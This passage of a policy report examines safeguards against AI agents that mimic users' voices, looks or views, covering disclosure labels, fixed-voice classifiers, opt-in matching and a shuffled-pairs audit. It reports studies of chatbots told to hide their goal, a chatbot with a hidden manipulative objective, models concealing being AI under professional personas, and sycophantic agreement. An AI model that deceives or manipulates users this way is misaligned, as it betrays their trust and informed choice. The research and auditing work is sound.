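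| EU consumer law in force | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if the agent poses as a customer |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposed) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Probably, if false claims affect a purchase |
| FTC powers (not banks) | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly | Yes, if false claims affect a purchase |
| Illinois biometric law (not banks) | Yes, if scanned | Yes, if it uses a voiceprint | No | No |
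| California and New York companion laws | No | No | No | No |
| China's interim measures (companions only) | If harmful | If harmful | If catering causes dependence and harm | If harmful |
| OpenAI and Anthropic model rules | Rarely | Rarely | Yes, for sycophancy | Partly |
| Voice-cloning firms' terms | No | Yes, if cloned | No | No |

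## Which safeguards could work?

The obvious way to close the gap in the law is to require companies to tell people when an AI has been designed to resemble them. Experiments with similar notices suggest that the effect would depend heavily on the notice's content. Other safeguards would limit which voices an agent can use, who chooses them, or what the operator does with a user's data. Auditors could check whether the operator kept to those limits.

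### Telling people they are talking to an AI

Merely labelling an agent as AI seems to do very little. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a policy. One group saw no label and another saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. A third group saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to conceal its goal. On a 100-point scale, opinions moved towards the chatbot by

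no label: 12.6 points

AI label: 13.1 points

AI label and instructions: 6.3 points

The label gave people almost no new information, since at least 98% of every group knew afterwards that they had talked to an AI. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) also found that labels did not make written policy messages less persuasive.

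Showing people the chatbot's instructions halved the effect, but they may have reacted mainly to the order to conceal the goal. A bank that announced its purpose would have no such order to reveal. The chatbot also relied on facts and evidence, and a notice might reduce the influence of a voice matched to the user's more or less than it reduces the influence of an argument.

People who saw the chatbot's instructions rated it about five points colder and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Disclosing the purpose of a well-meant chatbot, such as one promoting vaccination, would presumably reduce its influence in the same way.

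Clinics may be able to disclose that an avatar is artificial without making patients much less willing to follow its advice. In Sartore and Signori's *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, a University of Verona study, 338 women aged 40 to 80 saw advice to have a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The advice came from either a human professional or her avatar, which the researchers clearly identified as AI. The women trusted the avatar less (5.08 against 5.73 out of 7) but were about as likely to say they would act on the advice (4.82 against 4.72).

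The published standard deviations give a 95% interval for the difference in intention from about 0.3 points lower for the avatar to 0.5 points higher, so a small reduction is still possible. Nobody in the study saw an avatar that concealed being an AI, so the study can't isolate the effect of disclosure. It does show that a drop in trust is poor evidence that a warning protected anyone, because people may follow the agent's suggestions anyway.

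Some people don't realise that a voice is synthetic, especially when it speaks their own dialect. Neil Kirk, a psychologist at Abertay University in Dundee, tested how short messages affected listeners in two experiments with 150 people each. *Vigilance towards AI voices can be nudged through a change in 'MINDSET'* (2026) reports that listeners called fewer voices human after reading that AI can convincingly produce Scottish accents and dialects. A general warning about AI deception had no measurable effect by itself.

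According to Abertay University's *Research underpins need for public awareness campaign to tackle AI-driven fraud*, the messages made people more cautious but no better at telling human voices from AI ones. In an invented example, a listener hears 100 human and 100 AI voices and judges 80 of the human voices and 60 of the AI voices to be human. After the message, those numbers fall to 65 and 45. She still gets 120 answers right, but she mistakes 15 more human voices for AI. More patients might therefore hang up on a real nurse with a Dundee accent.

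Operators also shouldn't rely on the language model to disclose that it is an AI. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) tested 16 models and found that they disclosed this only 22.7% of the time when playing a neurosurgeon. An instruction to answer honestly about their true nature raised the rate to 66.6%, while a general instruction to be honest raised it only to 26.2%. A recorded announcement at the start of a call would be more reliable.

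### Telling people about the match

A caller who knows that a voice is synthetic may not know that it was matched to her own. In the trust game with cloned voices, telling players that their partner was an AI didn't weaken the clone's effect, but nobody told them whose voice it was. No experiment seems to have tested a notice such as "we made this voice sound like yours".

The closest evidence comes from political advertisements. For *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) ran three studies with 1,767 participants in total. They showed participants written advertisements that either matched or didn't match their level of openness to experience, a personality trait. Some of the matched advertisements came with a pop-up warning, which in the later studies said that the text "appears to be written in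 a style tailored to appeal to you".

On a five-point scale, people rated matched advertisements 0.15 to 0.22 points more persuasive than the others. The warning reduced their ratings by only 0.03 to 0.06 points, and the reduction was statistically significant in just one study. Averaged across the three studies, the warning removed

0.041 / 0.178 ≈ 23%

of the advantage. Carrella and colleagues call the warning's effect practically equivalent to zero, but they count anything smaller than 0.126 points as negligible, and that is about 70% of the advantage they wanted to remove. The studies therefore show that the warning left much of the advantage intact, without showing that it was useless. Some people may even have taken it as a recommendation, since it told them the advertisement suited them.

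Noticing personalisation doesn't necessarily protect people either. In Rahman, Cowan and Desai's *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), 240 people ranked three stocks, discussed them with an AI that argued for a particular ranking, and ranked them again. When the AI framed its arguments around a person's values and circumstances, 59.2% reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it didn't. They noticed the personalisation and felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more trustworthy or likeable. Adapting the AI's manner to the person's personality, which is closer to user-matched design, had no reliable effect on the rankings.

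*Sensed but Not Told* suggests that disclosure may change ratings more than opinions. Its 24 participants wore headsets that measured their heart rate and pupils while a chatbot argued against their views. Before they knew about this, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive, out of 7, when it received the measurements than when it didn't. After disclosure, the gap fell to 0.33 points, but the measurements' effect on their opinions didn't clearly shrink. The experiment was so small that it could have missed a large reduction, and disclosure always came halfway through, when participants may also have been getting tired.

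More detailed warnings can work much better, at least for manipulative text. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden objective. Some used an interface that flagged manipulative wording in each reply, named the tactic and explained what the chatbot might be trying to achieve. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards the chatbot's objective than other participants' did.

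Every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, so the experiment can't show how much false alarms would damage trust in an honest tutor or counsellor. Flagging phrases also wouldn't reveal that an agent's voice had been matched to the caller's, because the match isn't in the words. A safeguard for voice calls could compare the two voices and display a similarity score during the call. The bank is unlikely to offer that, but the phone's own software could.

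Teaching people to spot tailoring is another possibility. *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021) found that filling in a short personality questionnaire made people up to 26 percentage points better at identifying advertisements targeted at them. The study did not measure whether this helped them resist the advertisements. Listening practice looks less promising. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* found that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not help them tell those voices from human ones.

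### Keeping the voice fixed

A company can prevent its agent from changing its voice instead of relying on users' vigilance. OpenAI did this after finding that GPT-4o, which processes and produces speech in a single neural network, occasionally imitated users by accident. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained the model on examples in which it kept to its assigned voice. The company also built a classifier, a separate program that checks the voice while the model speaks and blocks the output if it doesn't match the chosen preset.

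OpenAI reports that in internal tests the classifier caught "100% of meaningful deviations" from the set voice, and that 4% of its alarms in English and 5% in other languages were false.

How often an ordinary user would get cut off depends on how common real deviations are, which those figures don't measure. Suppose half of the English test conversations contained a deviation. A precision of 0.96 would then mean about 4.2 false alarms per 100 normal conversations. At that rate, if only one real conversation in 10,000 contained a deviation, the classifier would stop that one and about 420 normal ones. OpenAI acknowledged disconnecting more conversations than necessary outside English, which could matter to a language student or to a patient who speaks Spanish with a health assistant.

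McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI is sunsetting ChatGPT Advanced and Standard voice next month*, reports that nearly all ChatGPT voice users have moved to the newer GPT-Live models and that the older modes will retire on 11 December 2026, except for live video and screen sharing. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) says that the new models were "policy-compliant by default" on voice cloning and impersonation in early testing, even without the safeguards around the model. It gives no rate for accidental imitation, so the new models can't be compared with GPT-4o on this point.

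A model's preset voice can still drift when developers customise the model. *Reproducing the Speech Labels of Qwen3-Omni's Talker* (2026) describes an open model that kept its preset voice almost perfectly when answering spoken questions. After additional training, its similarity to that voice was only 0.74 to 0.81 for spoken questions, compared with 0.995 for typed ones. The paper doesn't show that the voice moved towards the speaker's, but anyone relying on a fixed voice would need to retest it each time the model is customised.

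Fixing the voices in ChatGPT also doesn't restrict businesses that build their own agents. OpenAI's *Create voice* lets them make a new voice from a recording or a written description. For a recording, OpenAI requires the speaker's recorded consent and limits the feature to eligible customers. xAI's *Model Capabilities* describes cloning a voice from a clip of up to two minutes for use in live agents. A written description needs no recording of the caller, so an operator could ask for "a woman in her sixties with a soft Glasgow accent" and use that voice with callers who sound similar.

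Recorded consent can double as disclosure. The statement Microsoft requires names the company that will make the synthetic voice, so a caller who reads it aloud will almost certainly understand that the company is copying their voice. But a patient who has already lost her speech can't record the statement, even if software could restore her voice from old recordings. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* lists personalised speech devices for such patients among the benefits of cloning. A consent rule should therefore let her agree in writing.

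Schools can approve a list of voices with many accents rather than use a single voice for everybody. Earlier research found that children did better at some reading tasks with voices from their own culture. But an approved voice could still be harmful. KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks* describes a survey of 277 people in which those who found their assistant more humanlike enjoyed it more and, in turn, saw less security risk. The survey can't establish cause.

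### Letting users choose

With opt-in matching, the agent starts with a voice, face or manner that doesn't depend on the user, and is matched to her only if she asks. Otherwise, the operator matches everyone and perhaps lets them switch it off. If only 5% of users change the setting, opt-in matching affects 5% of them and opt-out matching affects 95%. A low figure is plausible, since most ChatGPT users have reportedly never opened its settings for how it talks.

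An operator could pick each user's starting voice at random from a varied set, since no single voice is neutral for everyone. Some users would get a voice like their own by chance, but the operator wouldn't be using the resemblance to influence them. No group would always hear its own accent while others never did.

Experts on cloned voices also favour choice. Kuch and colleagues advise against giving robots familiar voices by default or without explicit consent, but accept that people might choose one for a robot they own. They also want people whose voices are cloned to be able to track, update and withdraw their consent.

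Letting users choose an AI that resembles them doesn't weaken its influence. People felt more rapport with a matched character that they had picked themselves, and picking it may have contributed to that rapport. Choice makes the influence easier to justify, but a patient who has chosen her AI counsellor's face may trust its bad advice just as readily.

The main drawback of opt-in matching for a clinic is that patients who would benefit may never find the setting. Asking every patient at the first appointment whether they want it would mostly solve this problem. A school could also let pupils choose, then check whether the choice improved their reading or only their enjoyment.

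The "off" setting also has to stop the matching itself. *Sensed but Not Told* calls for a mode in which the system really doesn't use bodily signals, and its experiment shows why users can't check this themselves. In one condition, participants believed the chatbot was receiving their measurements when it wasn't.

### Recognition and tailoring need different limits

A company can use a voice or face to identify someone or to tailor an agent to her, and limiting one use may not limit the other. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify people by their voices, and the share of such requests it handled correctly rose from 83% to 98%. The refusals protect a stranger's privacy, but an agent can copy a caller's accent without knowing her name. GPT-4o would also answer, with some hedging, that a speaker sounded British, and an operator would need only that to assign her a British agent.

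A bank can use a customer's voiceprint to prevent fraud without also using it to persuade her. It could store the voiceprint in a security system that returns only "match" or "no match", and block access by the software that produces the agent's voice. Outsiders could check this separation more easily than a promise in a privacy notice.

Withholding the caller's audio from the program that speaks works well when separate programs turn speech into text, write a reply and read it out, because the last program can work without that audio. It doesn't work for models like GPT-4o, which take in and produce sound within one network, so the operator has to check their output.

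Limits on data can also remove useful adaptation. A health assistant should understand a patient's dialect and slow down if she can't follow, and a tutor should remember which fractions a pupil got wrong. Restricting what the company may do with information about a user would be better than stopping the system from receiving it. Opinions are particularly hard to withhold, because a user may state hers in the same message as her question. Switching off memory would prevent the system from matching views she expressed in past conversations, but it could still match those she expresses in the current one.

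### A test with shuffled pairs

An auditor can detect matching without finding out why it happened. The auditor measures how similar each user is to the agent they received, then shuffles the agents among the users and measures again. If the agents were not matched to the users, the real pairs should be about as similar as the shuffled ones.

The following figures are invented. Four people phone the same company, and the auditor computes the cosine similarity between each caller's voiceprint and the voiceprint of every agent:

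| | Ana's agent | Ben's agent | Chloe's agent | Dev's agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Chloe | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Dev | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 |

The real pairs lie on the diagonal:

average of the real pairs = (0.50 + 0.60 + 0.40 + 0.50) / 4 = 0.50

average of the other twelve pairs = 2.40 / 12 = 0.20

There are 24 ways to assign four agents to four callers, and the real assignment has the highest average. If the company had ignored voices when assigning agents, the chance of this would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. With hundreds of callers there are too many possible assignments to list, so the auditor would shuffle the agents at random several thousand times and count how often the shuffled average was at least as high as the real one.

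A larger sample also helps to catch an operator that matches only some of its users. Suppose it matches one caller in 20 and raises their similarity by 0.3. The overall average then rises by only 0.015. If similarities vary between pairs with a standard deviation of 0.15, an 80% chance of detecting the rise requires about

(2.8 × 0.15 / 0.015)² = 784 callers

Several innocent causes could produce the same pattern. German speakers normally get a German-speaking agent, so the auditor should shuffle only among callers who use the same language. Noise on a shared phone line may make two voices measure as more alike, so the agent's audio should come directly from the company's system. The auditor should separately analyze callers who chose their own agent.

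People also adjust their speech to whoever they are talking to. To avoid mistaking this for a change in the agent, the auditor should take the caller's voiceprint from her first few sentences and compare it with the agent's voice at the start and end of the call. Greater similarity at the end would reveal a drifting voice like the bank's. *A Novel Automatic Framework for Speaker Drift Detection in Synthesized Speech* (2026) provides mathematical support for using cosine similarity between segments of speech to detect such changes.

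The test works for opinions if the auditor measures agreement instead of cosine similarity. Suppose 70% of users favour a new tax. A chatbot that always favours it will agree with 70% of them, and shuffling the conversations won't change that figure, so the auditor won't mistake a popular opinion for matching. For a sycophantic chatbot that sides with each user 90% of the time, shuffling would lower agreement to about 56%.

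To check whether a system mirrors its users' dialect, an auditor could count features such as the habitual "be" of African American English in each user's messages and in the system's replies. The auditor could then compare how close the two rates are in real conversations and when each user's messages are paired with replies from someone else's conversation. Using only replies from conversations on the same topic would prevent shared subject matter from being mistaken for shared style.

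### What an auditor would need

An auditor running this test on real conversations needs recordings or transcripts and a record of which agent each user had and who chose it. The operator could compute the similarity scores and hand over only the resulting table, which protects users' privacy but lets a dishonest operator alter the numbers. The auditor should at least be able to recompute a random sample of the scores from the original audio.

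The audit requires voiceprints, which some callers may not want made. Using volunteers who all phone with the same script would avoid this problem and also rule out differences in what callers ask for. A clinic wouldn't have to share therapy sessions, and a school wouldn't have to share children's voices. Synthetic callers could replace volunteers in some tests, much as OpenAI used synthetic speech to play the user when it evaluated GPT-4o. But tests with synthetic callers would miss matching that depends on a long history with a real customer.

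Small clinics and schools can't be expected to run such tests, but the company that sells them the agent could test it once for all its customers and again after each update.

If the test finds a match, the auditor still has to test whether the matching changes what people do. The most direct way is to switch it off for a random half of users and compare how many in each half buy the policy, take the loan or finish the course. Satisfaction surveys wouldn't be enough, because in the stock-ranking experiment by Rahman and colleagues, personalised arguments changed people's decisions without any detectable change in their ratings of the AI.
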